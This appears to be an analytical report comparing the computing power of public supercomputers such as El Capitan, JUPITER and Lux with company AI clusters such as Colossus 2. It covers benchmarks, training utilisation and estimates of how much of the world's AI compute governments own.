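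In dense 8-bit arithmetic, the two machines would have 550 exaflops, a quarter of the advertised figure. Dividing that by the H100's 1.979 petaflops gives about 278,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the same as Colossus 1.

The Argonne machines' 2,200 exaflops is about 1,200 times El Capitan's HPL score of 1.809 exaflops, but the first figure is for sparse 4-bit arithmetic and the second is for 64-bit. At dense 8-bit precision, the Argonne machines would have about 550 exaflops and El Capitan has about 88, so the ratio for AI work is a little over six. That would still be a very large increase for a national laboratory.

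The two machines' usefulness for simulation is harder to judge, because Nvidia has two generations of Blackwell chips with the same sparse 4-bit speed. The machines would have 4.4 exaflops at 64 bits with GB200s, more than El Capitan's listed peak, but 0.15 exaflops with GB300s, less than half as much as Lux.

### Six machines in two formats

The next table applies the chip ratings to four government machines and two company sites. It leaves out the small contribution of separate CPUs.

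| System | Chips | 64-bit, vector / matrix (exaflops) | Dense 8-bit (exaflops) | H100-equivalents at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 45,000 MI300A | 2.8 / 5.5 | 88 | 44,600 |
| JUPITER Booster | 23,536 GH200 | 0.8 / 1.6 | 47 | 23,500 |
| Lux | About 4,030 MI355X | 0.3 / 0.3 | 20 | 10,100 |
| LineShine | 45,360 LX2 CPUs | 2.7, listed peak | About 40, integers only | 20,200 |
| Colossus 1 | 200,000 H100 and H200; 30,000 GB200 GPUs | 8.0 / 14.6 | 546 | 276,000 |
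| Colossus 2, September 2026 | 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 GPUs | 5.0 / 5.0 | 2,750 | 1,390,000 |

The Colossus 2 row uses Musk's count from September because calculating the 64-bit column requires the exact mix of chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of November is 6% higher, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents.

TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* puts Lux at about 4,030 chips. Multiplying that count by the exact 8-bit speed of each chip gives 20.3 exaflops, or about 10,250 H100-equivalents. The table uses the laboratory's rounded figure of 20 exaflops, which gives about 10,100.

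In March 2025, Pilz and colleagues found that El Capitan, the largest known public AI supercomputer, had 22% of the 16-bit speed of Colossus (now called Colossus 1), which then had 200,000 H100s and H200s. El Capitan's chip, the MI300A, is almost exactly as fast as an H100 at both 16 and 8 bits, so the result is close to the ratio of the chip counts, 45,000 to 200,000, and is also 22% at 8 bits. By September 2026, El Capitan had hardly changed, but it had only about 3% of the 8-bit speed of Colossus 2.

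At 64 bits, El Capitan had about 41% of Colossus's rated speed in March 2025, on both the vector and the matrix ratings. The MI300A is much faster than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic, but Colossus had more than four times as many chips. An older company cluster can therefore have a higher 64-bit peak than the leading government machines, even though it was built for AI. SpaceXAI has not published an HPL score for Colossus 1, so its lead is in rated speed only.

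### Does El Capitan beat Colossus 2 at 64 bits?

Most of the chips at Colossus 2 are GB300s, and Nvidia gave up nearly all of that chip's 64-bit speed in favour of AI. A rack of 72 GB200 GPUs has 2,880 teraflops at 64 bits, while Nvidia lists 100 teraflops for 72 GB300s, or about 1.4 each. From the GB200 to the GB300, 64-bit speed fell by a factor of 29, dense 4-bit speed rose by half, and 8-bit speed stayed the same. An H100 from 2022 has almost 50 times the 64-bit matrix speed of a GB300.

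At Colossus 2, the 110,000 GB200s supply 4.4 exaflops at 64 bits. The 440,000 GB300s add only 0.6, less than JUPITER has. The total is 5.0 exaflops.

Whether El Capitan or Colossus 2 is ahead depends on which of El Capitan's two ratings is used. Colossus 2 leads by a factor of 1.8 if El Capitan is counted at its vector rating of 2.8 exaflops, but El Capitan leads by about 10% at its matrix rating of 5.5 exaflops. The TOP500 list evidently uses the vector rating, since its peak for El Capitan works out to 62.7 teraflops per chip. The chip's vector rating is 61.3 teraflops, and its CPU cores probably supply the rest.

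The TOP500 does not treat all machines this way. JUPITER's listed peak is 52 teraflops per chip, while the H100 generation's vector rating is 34. Its HPL score works out to 42 teraflops per chip, which is also above the vector rating, so JUPITER must have used its matrix units for the test. Comparing El Capitan's 64-bit peak from the TOP500 with Colossus 2's from a data sheet would favour Colossus 2, because an outsider would naturally use the highest rating for the company's chips.

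The matrix rating is fairer for dense matrix calculations like those in HPL, and it puts El Capitan slightly ahead. For work that relies on vector units, Colossus 2 has the higher peak. The two machines are close on either rating, even though Colossus 2 has twelve times as many accelerators and about 31 times the 8-bit speed.

Musk hoped to add another 660,000 GB300s to Colossus 2 by the end of 2026. They would more than double its 8-bit speed but raise its 64-bit peak by only 18%, to about 5.9 exaflops, slightly above El Capitan's matrix rating.

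### Emulating 64-bit arithmetic

Software can recover some of the lost 64-bit speed by building each long multiplication out of short ones. The principle is the same as in school arithmetic. A machine that can only multiply two-digit numbers can still work out 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. It needs four products:

- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts as 6,720,000
- 12 × 78 = 936, which counts as 93,600
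- 34 × 56 = 1,904, which counts as 190,400
- 34 × 78 = 2,652

They add up to 7,006,652, the exact answer. For matrices, the software splits every number the same way, multiplies the resulting matrices of short numbers on the chip's fast AI units, then scales each result appropriately and adds them together.

The number of products rises quickly as the pieces get shorter. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, one of them implicit. An 8-bit integer can hold seven of them plus a sign, so a simple method needs eight pieces and 64 products. Leaving out the products that are too small to affect the final digits reduces the number to 36. The common 8-bit floating-point format holds four significant digits, so the same method needs 14 pieces and 105 products, again leaving out the small ones.

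Whether this is worthwhile depends on the chip. The break-even point is its 8-bit speed divided by its 64-bit speed:

| Chip | 8-bit floating-point operations in the time of one 64-bit operation |
|---|---|
| MI300A | 16 |
| H100 | 30 |
| GB200 | 125 |
| GB300 | 3,600 |

A method that replaces each 64-bit operation with 105 low-precision ones would slow down 64-bit work on an H100 or an MI300A and barely speed it up on a GB200. On a GB300, it could raise the 64-bit speed from 1.4 teraflops to a theoretical limit of about 48, which is more than an H100's vector speed. At that limit, the 440,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 would go from 0.6 exaflops to about 21, almost four times El Capitan's matrix peak.

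Recent work has turned to 8-bit floating point because Nvidia has kept that format fast while cutting integer speed. The integer method could reach about 139 teraflops on a GB200 but less than 5 on a GB300. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* relies on the 8-bit format to argue that science can do without 64-bit circuits.

The limits of 48 and 139 teraflops don't include the time needed to split the numbers and add the results, though more efficient methods can reduce the number of products. The larger problem is that emulation mainly helps with multiplying large matrices. A weather code that repeatedly combines each patch of air with its neighbours may do little matrix multiplication, and it often spends more time waiting for data from memory than doing arithmetic.

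The software can also lose accuracy because it usually gives all the numbers in a row of a matrix the same scale before it splits them. If one number is a billion times larger than another in its row, the smaller one can lose many of its digits unless the software splits them into more pieces, which takes more time.

Emulation can therefore compensate for the fall in 64-bit speed in some scientific work, but that doesn't justify adding 21 exaflops to Colossus 2's row in the table. A comparison should list native and emulated speeds separately, along with the program that produced the emulated result.

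### TPUs, Trainium and Chinese chips

The formula also works for Google's TPUs if the number of chips and their dense speed are available. Epoch AI converts 125,600 seventh-generation TPUs at Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses, to 293,000 H100-equivalents. Each TPU therefore counts as 2.33 H100s, slightly less than a GB200 GPU.

The difficulty with TPUs is usually finding out how many there are. Google has kept most of them in its own data centres and says little about where they are. Pilz and colleagues estimate that Google had produced more than four million TPUs by 2025, and their dataset includes fewer than 4% of them. When Epoch AI has to infer a count from a site's power, it uses an overhead factor of 1.74, taken from Nvidia's GB200 server. If the true figure for TPUs were 1.5, the site would have 16% more chips, and therefore 16% more H100-equivalents, than estimated.

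Amazon's Trainium chips have the same problem, and an estimate may also depend on guessing the chip's generation. Before October 2026, Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle worked out to about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The buildings it added that month have about 1,040 per megawatt, which suggests that Epoch AI assumes a newer chip there. If they instead have the same mix of chips as the old buildings, the site's total would be about 782,000 H100-equivalents, not 818,000.

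The published speed of a Chinese system may be unclear. Pilz and colleagues found that official announcements often leave out the chip type, the number of chips or the number format. Some give only the number of server racks, or one total for several campuses. An announcement of "10 exaflops" would mean about 10,100 H100-equivalents if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and about 5,100 if it is for 8-bit. If it is also a sparse speed, both numbers halve. Without further evidence, the result is a range from about 2,500 to 10,100 H100-equivalents.

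Chinese sites may also mix domestic and imported chips. In early November 2026, Epoch AI listed the 118,000 Ascend 910C chips at Huawei's Horinger site as 89,000 H100-equivalents, or about three-quarters of an H100 each. It had assumed that Huawei's Wuhu site held about 100,000 of the same chip, but its revised estimate has only 22,800, along with two other Ascend models and 83,600 H20s, which Nvidia designed for sale in China. The change in chips cut the site's estimated computing capacity by almost half, although its power figure hardly changed.

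Converting to H100-equivalents can understate how useful the H20 is for inference. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, so the 83,600 H20s at Wuhu are equivalent to only about 12,000 H100s. But its fast memory lets it match the H100 on some inference work, because the speed of generating text often depends more on moving a model's weights from memory than on arithmetic. For a site that mostly answers users' requests, Pilz and colleagues recommend comparing memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read and write data in memory, instead of FLOP/s. The H20s at Wuhu would count as far more than 12,000 H100s by that measure.

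## How to get from peak speed to useful work

Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 GPUs have the same dense peak speed at 8 bits, so 8,192 of either count as about 20,700 H100-equivalents. In June 2026 companies timed both on the same AI training test. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0*, the GB200s took 3.34 minutes and the GB300s took 2.02. Some of the difference probably comes from the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which some entrants used, and some from memory, networks and software.

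Peak speed is the speed a machine would reach if every arithmetic circuit were busy on every clock cycle. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, for other chips, or for someone to restart a crashed job.

### What keeps chips waiting

Engineers at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) have published an unusually frank account of these delays, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026). It describes what went wrong in 2025 when they helped Swiss universities train Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion weights, on up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GH200 superchips in the public supercomputer Alps.

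The network became the main bottleneck once the software ran correctly. The chips on Alps pooled their corrections to the model in many small messages, each with a fixed delay, so combining these into fewer, larger messages saved time. When the network was busy, short control messages also got stuck behind bulk data, so the engineers moved the control messages to a separate traffic class. After these changes, each GPU in a group of 4,096 still did only about 80% of the work it did in a small group.

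**Memory bandwidth** limits how quickly a chip can fetch the numbers it works on. Each second, an H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations but read only 3.35 trillion bytes, so it needs to do about 295 operations per byte to stay busy. Multiplying large matrices can meet that requirement because it reuses each number many times. Training consists mostly of such work, and the Alps engineers gained speed by slowing the memory down and giving the saved power to the GPU cores. Many simulations, and AI models answering one user at a time, do fewer operations per byte and need faster memory instead.

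**Software** can slow a job or stop it altogether. One of Nvidia's software libraries occasionally crashed at start-up, which rarely affected jobs on a few nodes but made large jobs almost certain to fail. If each node had a 0.5% chance of crashing, a job on 1,024 nodes (4,096 GPUs) would start successfully about once in 170 attempts. The engineers also rewrote one small part of the model's code and made it about 20% faster on the same chips.

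**Failures** matter more in training than in a benchmark, because a training run lasts for months and one broken node can stop all the others. Developers therefore save the model's state at intervals. The Apertus team did this every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at the speed and step size in their scaling tests. At that rate, a crash would lose 12 minutes of work on average across 4,096 GPUs, or about 800 GPU-hours, plus the time needed to restart.

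**Scheduling** is a particular problem on public machines. Alps also serves weather forecasters and other scientists, whose jobs slowed down the shared disks until CSCS moved the training data to faster storage. Jobs on Alps have time limits, so the Apertus team had to chain one job to the next and save the model shortly before each limit. Companies avoid some of these problems by giving a cluster to one team, but their clusters still have idle periods. The Information describes AI training as "bursty", because GPU use falls while researchers study their results and decide what to try next.

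### Three tests of the same machines

The TOP500 organisers publish results for three tests that strain a machine in different ways. The table gives the scores of the four fastest machines on the list.

| Machine | HPL, share of 64-bit peak | HPCG score | HPCG as share of HPL | HPL-MxP score | HPL-MxP as multiple of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 80% | 22.0 petaflops | 1.0% | 7.9 exaflops | 3.6 |
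| El Capitan | 64% | 17.4 petaflops | 1.0% | 16.7 exaflops | 9.2 |
| Frontier | 66% | 14.1 petaflops | 1.0% | 11.4 exaflops | 8.4 |
| Aurora | 51% | 5.6 petaflops | 0.6% | 11.6 exaflops | 11.5 |

HPL, the equation-solving test behind the ranking, is the most favorable of the three to a 64-bit machine. Most of its work is multiplying large matrices, so the chips rarely wait for memory. Even Lux, which Oak Ridge bought mainly for AI, reached about 70% of its 64-bit peak, according to TechRadar.

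*HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that separate the three causes of Aurora's low share. A single node reached 139 teraflops on HPL, about 75% of its listed peak. When 9,234 nodes worked together, each delivered 79% of that, partly because they had to exchange data. Together, these two losses leave 59% of the listed peak for the nodes used. The rest of the shortfall arises because Aurora's listed peak covers all 10,624 nodes, and the test used 13% fewer.

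The same paper shows that the network matters most near the end of an HPL run. HPL removes one block of unknowns at a time, so the remaining matrix keeps shrinking. Early steps are almost entirely arithmetic, but towards the end there is little left to calculate between messages, so communication takes up more of the time.

#### HPCG

The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test (HPCG) also solves equations, but nearly all the coefficients are zero, as in a simulation where each patch of air affects only its neighbours. The computer repeatedly reads the remaining numbers and does very little arithmetic with each. HotHardware's *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally* calls the test a good analogue of common scientific and engineering work.

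Scores are so low because memory speed limits them, so faster arithmetic circuits would not raise them. In a rough calculation, an H100 can read about 420 billion 64-bit numbers per second from its memory. If it does one multiplication and one addition with each, it reaches 0.84 teraflops, a little over 1% of its 64-bit matrix peak.

HPCG can also reverse a ranking. In TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), Japan's Fugaku scores 16.0 petaflops and beats Frontier, although Frontier is three times as fast on HPL. Fugaku retains 3.6% of its HPL speed on HPCG, compared with 1.0% for Frontier. A laboratory whose main work resembles HPCG would therefore lose speed by replacing Fugaku with Frontier, despite Frontier's higher HPL ranking. JUPITER had not submitted an HPCG result by June 2026.

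#### HPL-MxP

HPL-MxP solves a dense set of equations mostly in low precision, then refines the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit one (Dongarra and Luszczek, *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, 2025). On Aurora, Goto and colleagues stored the matrix as 16-bit numbers, which take up a quarter of the memory, so they could solve twice as many equations as in HPL, the 64-bit test. Frontier and Aurora have almost equal HPL-MxP scores, according to DataCentreNews UK, although Frontier is a third faster on HPL.

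LineShine's gain of only 3.6 times is close to the most its chips allow, since they are just four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. LineShine reached over 70% of its 16-bit peak of about 11 exaflops. El Capitan's 16.7 exaflops are less than 40% of its 16-bit peak, which is 44 exaflops based on AMD's chip rating. The multiple in the last column therefore depends more on the design of the chips than on the quality of the run. El Capitan may have more to gain from further tuning, if its run used the whole machine.

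HPL-MxP resembles AI work more closely than HPL does, but it still measures how fast a machine solves equations over a few hours. It doesn't test reading training data, saving a model or running continuously for months.

### MLPerf and the missing company sites

MLPerf Training, the test that showed a difference between the GB200 and the GB300, measures how long a system needs to train a given model to a set quality. The industry consortium MLCommons (2026) publishes the results, which covered 95 different systems in the June round. The largest model was DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Entrants do only a small part of the training, which keeps the cost down.

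In these results, returns diminish as a cluster grows. On DeepSeek V3, 512 GB200s took 27.6 minutes and 8,192 took 3.34 minutes, so sixteen times as many chips were only about eight times as fast. Other systems scale better. Google reports 96% scaling efficiency up to 4,096 of its TPUs in the November round.

No entry comes close to the size of a large campus. Schilling (2026) reports in *MLPerf Training v6.1* that the largest November entry used 10,240 GPUs, less than 2% of the number that Musk reported at Colossus 2. One likely reason is that the test takes only about two minutes on 8,192 GPUs, so running it on half a million would mostly measure network delays. Nvidia, Google and the cloud companies behind the largest entries sell or rent out chips, and a good result helps them find customers. A company that trains its own models has little incentive to enter, and the same reasons to stay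 out as it has with the TOP500.

MLPerf is therefore good evidence of how a type of chip performs in groups of up to about 10,000, but it doesn't measure Colossus 2, Abilene or New Carlisle as a whole.

### Utilisation in training

For real training runs, developers report utilisation, usually as model FLOP utilisation (MFU). SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* defines it as the operations that the model logically requires, divided by those the hardware could have done in the same time at peak speed:

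Utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak speed

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and Apertus took slightly more. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), estimates 6.74 × 10^24 operations for 15 trillion tokens, or about 450 billion per token. Each GPU on Alps processed 723 tokens per second, which comes to 325 teraflops, or 33% of the chip's 16-bit peak.

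That figure is for a run that is going well. The same report estimates that the whole job would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. Dividing the total operations by the number those GPUs could do in 90 days at peak speed gives a utilisation of 21%. Anyone planning a project needs this lower figure, though people describing how well the software runs usually quote the higher one.

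Recent values from other developers are mostly in the same range:

| Training run | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, running smoothly | 4,096 GH200s | 33% |
| Apertus 70B, including overheads | 4,096 GH200s | 21% |
| EngGPT2, main training | Up to 512 GPUs | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| Mecellem, Turkish legal models | Up to 400 H100s | 19 to 21% |
| Beam, main training | Not given | 21% when steady, 18% with restarts |
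| xAI, spring 2026 | About 500,000 Nvidia GPUs | 11% |

The figures come from *EngGPT2* (2026), *Mecellem Models* (2026), *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and The Information. Later stages of training can be much less efficient. Beam's utilisation fell to 14% when its developers trained it on texts of 32,000 tokens, and to 8% on texts of 512,000 tokens.

xAI's 11% comes from an internal memo that a person described to The Information. A researcher at a rival company called it appallingly low, but also said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to pass 40%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, sets 40% as the target. It is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job, but an optimistic one for a whole project.

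Utilisation, like peak speed, can change with the number format. A GB200 that does 1,000 teraflops of useful work has a utilisation of 40% against its 16-bit peak, 20% against its 8-bit peak and 10% against its 4-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides by the 16-bit peak even for training in 4-bit arithmetic, which makes runs in different formats comparable. If xAI's memo used the 8-bit peak, its 11% would be 22% against the 16-bit peak, about the same as the others.

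### Why running a model depends on memory

The chips running a model must read every active weight from memory to write one token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, which fill 140 gigabytes. Each token takes 140 billion operations, or one per byte read.

An Nvidia B200 can read 8 trillion bytes per second from memory. To generate each token for a single user, it must read all the model's weights, which take up 140 billion bytes for a model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. It could therefore generate at most 57 tokens per second. At that rate it would be doing 8 teraflops of arithmetic out of a possible 2,250, a utilisation of 0.4%. Companies raise utilisation by serving many users at once, since the chip can read a weight once and apply it to everyone's request. But each conversation also takes up memory,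 which limits how many a chip can handle.

A count in H100-equivalents doesn't include memory speed. Each of the 50,000 H200s at Colossus 1 counts as one H100, but it reads 4.8 trillion bytes per second from memory instead of 3.35 trillion and could generate text up to 43% faster. Anthropic would benefit if it uses those chips to answer its customers.

### One training run on three machines

With a utilisation figure, it is easy to estimate how long a machine would need for a given model:

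Training time = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

Outsiders estimate that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Peak speeds here are for dense 16-bit arithmetic because most published utilisation figures refer to 16-bit peaks. El Capitan's peak is 44.1 exaflops. At 40% utilisation, it would do 1.76 × 10^19 useful operations per second and need 28 million seconds, or 328 days, for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

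| Machine | 16-bit peak | Whole machine, 40% | Whole machine, 20% | A tenth of the machine, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 23.3 exaflops | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 17 years |
| El Capitan | 44.1 exaflops | 328 days | 1.8 years | 9 years |
| Colossus 2, September 2026 | 1,375 exaflops | 10.5 days | 21 days | 105 days |

Differences in utilisation are far too small to close this gap. At xAI's reported utilisation of 11%, Colossus 2 would still finish in 38 days, almost nine times as fast as El Capitan at 40%.

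The Colossus 2 row assumes that all 550,000 GPUs could work on one job, which nobody has shown. The site's first cluster of 110,000 GB200s is a safer basis for comparison. At 40% of peak speed, it would take 53 days, still about a sixth of El Capitan's time. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut the time on all three machines by up to half, but it rarely saves that much because the network and memory don't get faster.

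### What sharing does to the result

The last column of the table is the most realistic one for a public machine, which normally runs many projects side by side. Sharing adds one more factor to the formula:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × share of the machine)

Only part of Lux's capacity is available to any one project. With about 504 nodes running all year, Lux would provide 4.4 million node-hours. TechRadar reports that Oak Ridge offers 3.5 million, about 79% of that. Half go to the Genesis Mission, and Oak Ridge sells the other half for private use. At 40% utilisation, all of Lux, running continuously, would take almost four years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With only the Genesis Mission's half of the available hours, it would take ten years, even if a single project got all of them. AMD has already named three projects, on fusion plants, new materials and river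 forecasting.

Dividing a machine this way doesn't waste its capacity. A hundred projects that each get 1% of JUPITER do about as much computing in total as one project that gets all of it, and perhaps more, because small jobs lose less time to network communication. For most science, this is a sensible use of public money. It rules out only work that needs a large part of the machine for months.

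Companies divide their clusters too, but they can decide within days to give most of a campus to one model. CSCS did something similar on a smaller scale when it temporarily gave the Apertus team extra nodes to meet its release deadline.

### Models trained on public machines

Apertus is the best-documented large model from a public supercomputer. Coles and colleagues call it the first of its kind for academia at 70 billion weights. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and early performance problems. The university teams released the model in September 2025 with its training code and details of its data.

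Its successor took less computing because the developers continued training the existing models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports roughly 2 million GPU-hours of logged training, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP at the first model's speed per GPU. The project was allocated 9 million GPU-hours, and the logged total excludes later training stages, tests, trial runs and idle time. A budget based on the final run alone would have been several times too small.

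Other public projects are much smaller. The Mecellem developers used MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona to further train existing models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights on Turkish legal texts. In the United States, Frontier has been used to train models with a trillion weights, according to TechRadar. The number of weights alone doesn't show how much computing the training took, because a short trial of a huge model can need less than the full training of a small one.

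Grok 4 is estimated to have used about 74 times as much computing as Apertus. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could repeat the Apertus run in under three and a half hours. Companies rarely publish the size of their newest runs, but the hardware allows runs much larger than Grok 4's. Using all of Colossus 2 for 90 days at 20% utilisation would provide about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, over 300 times as much as Apertus used.

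Part of the gap comes from how CSCS divided its machine. Apertus used at most 38% of the GH200s on Alps, for about three months. If CSCS had given the project all of them for a year, at the 21% utilisation that accounts for overheads, the run could have reached about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than ten times the actual run, but a seventh of the estimate for Grok 4.

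## How to add up public and private totals

No one keeps an official register of the world's AI computers, so any total for companies or governments is an estimate. One method is to list individual machines and sort them by owner. Another is to start with the number of AI chips manufacturers have sold and work out who bought them. Each method misses things the other includes, so a careful comparison uses both.

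### Listing the machines

The most detailed public list comes from Pilz and colleagues. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows, and added searches by country and year. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages. This produced about 2,500 possible systems, which they checked by hand. They found others in the TOP500, MLPerf results and records of notable AI models. Two Chinese-speaking analysts also searched for systems in China.

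A system qualified if it had AI chips, stood on one campus and had at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time it opened. By March 2025 the minimum was about 2,000 H100-equivalents. The full dataset has 825 entries, but the researchers left many of them out of their totals:

- 113 were still only planned.
- 99 did not fit the definition, mostly because they were too small.
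- 92 were possible duplicates.
- 36 were, or might have been, spread over several sites.
- 15 were too uncertain.

After these exclusions, 470 systems remain, 389 of which opened in 2019 or later. The study's headline figure of 500 covers systems from 2019 to 2025 before most of the exclusions. When an owner expanded a cluster, the larger version replaced the earlier one, so the first 100,000 chips at Colossus were counted only once.

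The researchers classed a system as private if a company owned it, and as public if a government body or university owned it. A third class, public/private, covers systems with owners from both sectors, as well as private projects that received more than 25% of their funding from a government. A company cluster with 20% government funding therefore counts as private, and a university cluster counts as public even if no ministry can use it.

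In 2019 companies owned just under 40% of the total 16-bit speed and public bodies about 60%. By March 2025 companies had about 80% and public bodies about 15%, with the rest in mixed ownership. The speed of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year for companies (90% confidence interval 2.5 to 2.9) and 1.9 for the public sector (1.6 to 2.2). If both sectors had grown at the same rate, a difference this large would appear by chance about 2% of the time. Epoch AI also publishes growth rates of 2.7 and 1.8 for each sector's total installed speed.

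The mixed class was small in 2025 but may grow. The planned sites that the dataset labels public/private include the second phase of Stargate UAE, at roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and a French campus, at 1.3 million. Both figures are rough guesses based on announced power. If the sites open at anything like those sizes, classifying them as public or private will affect the totals more than all the national laboratories combined.

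### What the list misses

The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of world capacity, so one machine can noticeably change the result. Colossus alone had about a sixth of the dataset's total speed in March 2025. Without it, the private share would fall from 80% to about 76%, so the companies' lead does not depend on a single site.

Uneven coverage matters more, because it makes the private share in the dataset too low. Judging by public reports of what each company owned, the researchers had found 43% of Meta's H100s, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. Governments usually announce their machines. Suppose, for illustration, that the researchers found half of all public capacity but only 15% of capacity overall. Public machines make up 15 of every 100 units of capacity in the dataset, so the world would have 30 public units out of 667. The public share would then be 4.5%, less than a third of the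 published 15%.

The dataset's gap in coverage of Google's TPUs also lowers the private share, since Google owns nearly all of them. TPUs make up about 2% of the speed in the dataset. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that is TPUs, or roughly 19% of the world total. Raising the TPU share of the dataset from 2% to 19%, with everything else in proportion, would lift the private share from 80% to about 83%. Measuring 16-bit speed lowers the private share too. It came out at about 85% when the researchers used each chip's fastest supported format instead.

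A few omissions instead make the public share look too small. Intelligence agencies and Chinese state centres have machines that outsiders know little about. The study also leaves out CPU-only machines such as Japan's Fugaku, and its minimum size excludes many small university clusters, although it excludes small company clusters too. But the true public share would be as high as 15% only if the researchers had missed public capacity as often as company capacity, which is unlikely because governments publish much more than companies do.

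The rise in the private share from 40% to 80% is less certain than the companies' present lead. Google was already using TPUs in 2019, and the search for systems from before 2019 used about 80% fewer search terms, so the private share was probably above 40% at the start. The researchers suggest that their data may understate the shift to private ownership, but that holds only if company systems became harder to find over time. If companies were just as secretive in 2019, the true rise could be smaller than the published one.

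### Counting the chips sold

The second method counts chip deliveries instead of searching for machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates deliveries by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, mainly from the companies' revenue, reported prices and analysts' estimates. For most of the results, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The total includes chips not yet installed and chips already retired, although the retired ones are few compared with recent sales.

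Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the release to 8 January 2026 and says the chips need over 10 gigawatts of power. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the peak 8-bit speed of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If the January figure describes the end of 2025, that rate implies about 24 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026.

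Two other published figures look similar but measure something else. In August 2026, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reported about 20 million AI chips worldwide, counting chips of all kinds rather than H100-equivalents. In November, ITPro reported 15.8 million H100-equivalents at the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks. If chip sales continued to grow at the same rate, those sites held less than half of the world total.

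Epoch AI divides the chips among owners by relying heavily on Nvidia's disclosures to investors. For example, Nvidia said that its five largest cloud and hyperscale customers accounted for a little over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Epoch AI splits that share partly by using analysts' estimates, which attribute about 21% of the revenue to Microsoft. It assigns TPUs to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. For SpaceXAI, it uses the site estimates for Colossus 1 and 2, so the chip count is not fully independent of the satellite work.

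Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the early 2024 share at about 60%, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. These figures already include the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, counted under the cloud companies that own them.

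### What is left for the public sector

The remaining 29% includes chips owned by SpaceXAI, Tesla, Chinese companies, dozens of specialist AI cloud companies and national laboratories, so only part of it is public. CoreWeave, the largest of the specialists, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI had about 550,000. Together they account for about 9% of a total of 15 million, which leaves at most 20% for everyone else, including all governments and universities.

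Some labels are misleading too. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 AI sales to "sovereign AI", its term for projects backed by governments outside the United States. Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these projects. Its "China" category likewise refers to buyers based in China, most of them companies, not to the Chinese state.

Combining the two methods gives a rough estimate of the public share. The public systems that Pilz and colleagues found add up to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits. JUPITER, LineShine and Lux have opened since and add about 54,000 at 8 bits. The sum is about 1.6% of 15 million. Even if the researchers missed half of all public capacity, the share would be around 3%. This estimate mixes formats and dates, and secret machines could raise it. Still, a public share in the low single digits fits the evidence better than 15%.

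The public share would probably be even lower if measured by how well chips run AI models. Epoch AI has an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent works with long documents. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that world capacity on this index grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak speed grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for half of the world's peak speed but 73% of its capacity on the index. El Capitan, JUPITER and most other large public machines use older chips. However, the index is calculated rather than measured, and in a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted output.

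### Checking the forecast for June 2026

Pilz and colleagues also extended their trends to June 2026, projecting a leading system with 500,000 H100-equivalents, 300,000 chips and a power requirement of 600 MW. Epoch AI's estimate for the largest site in late May was about 760,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 50% more.

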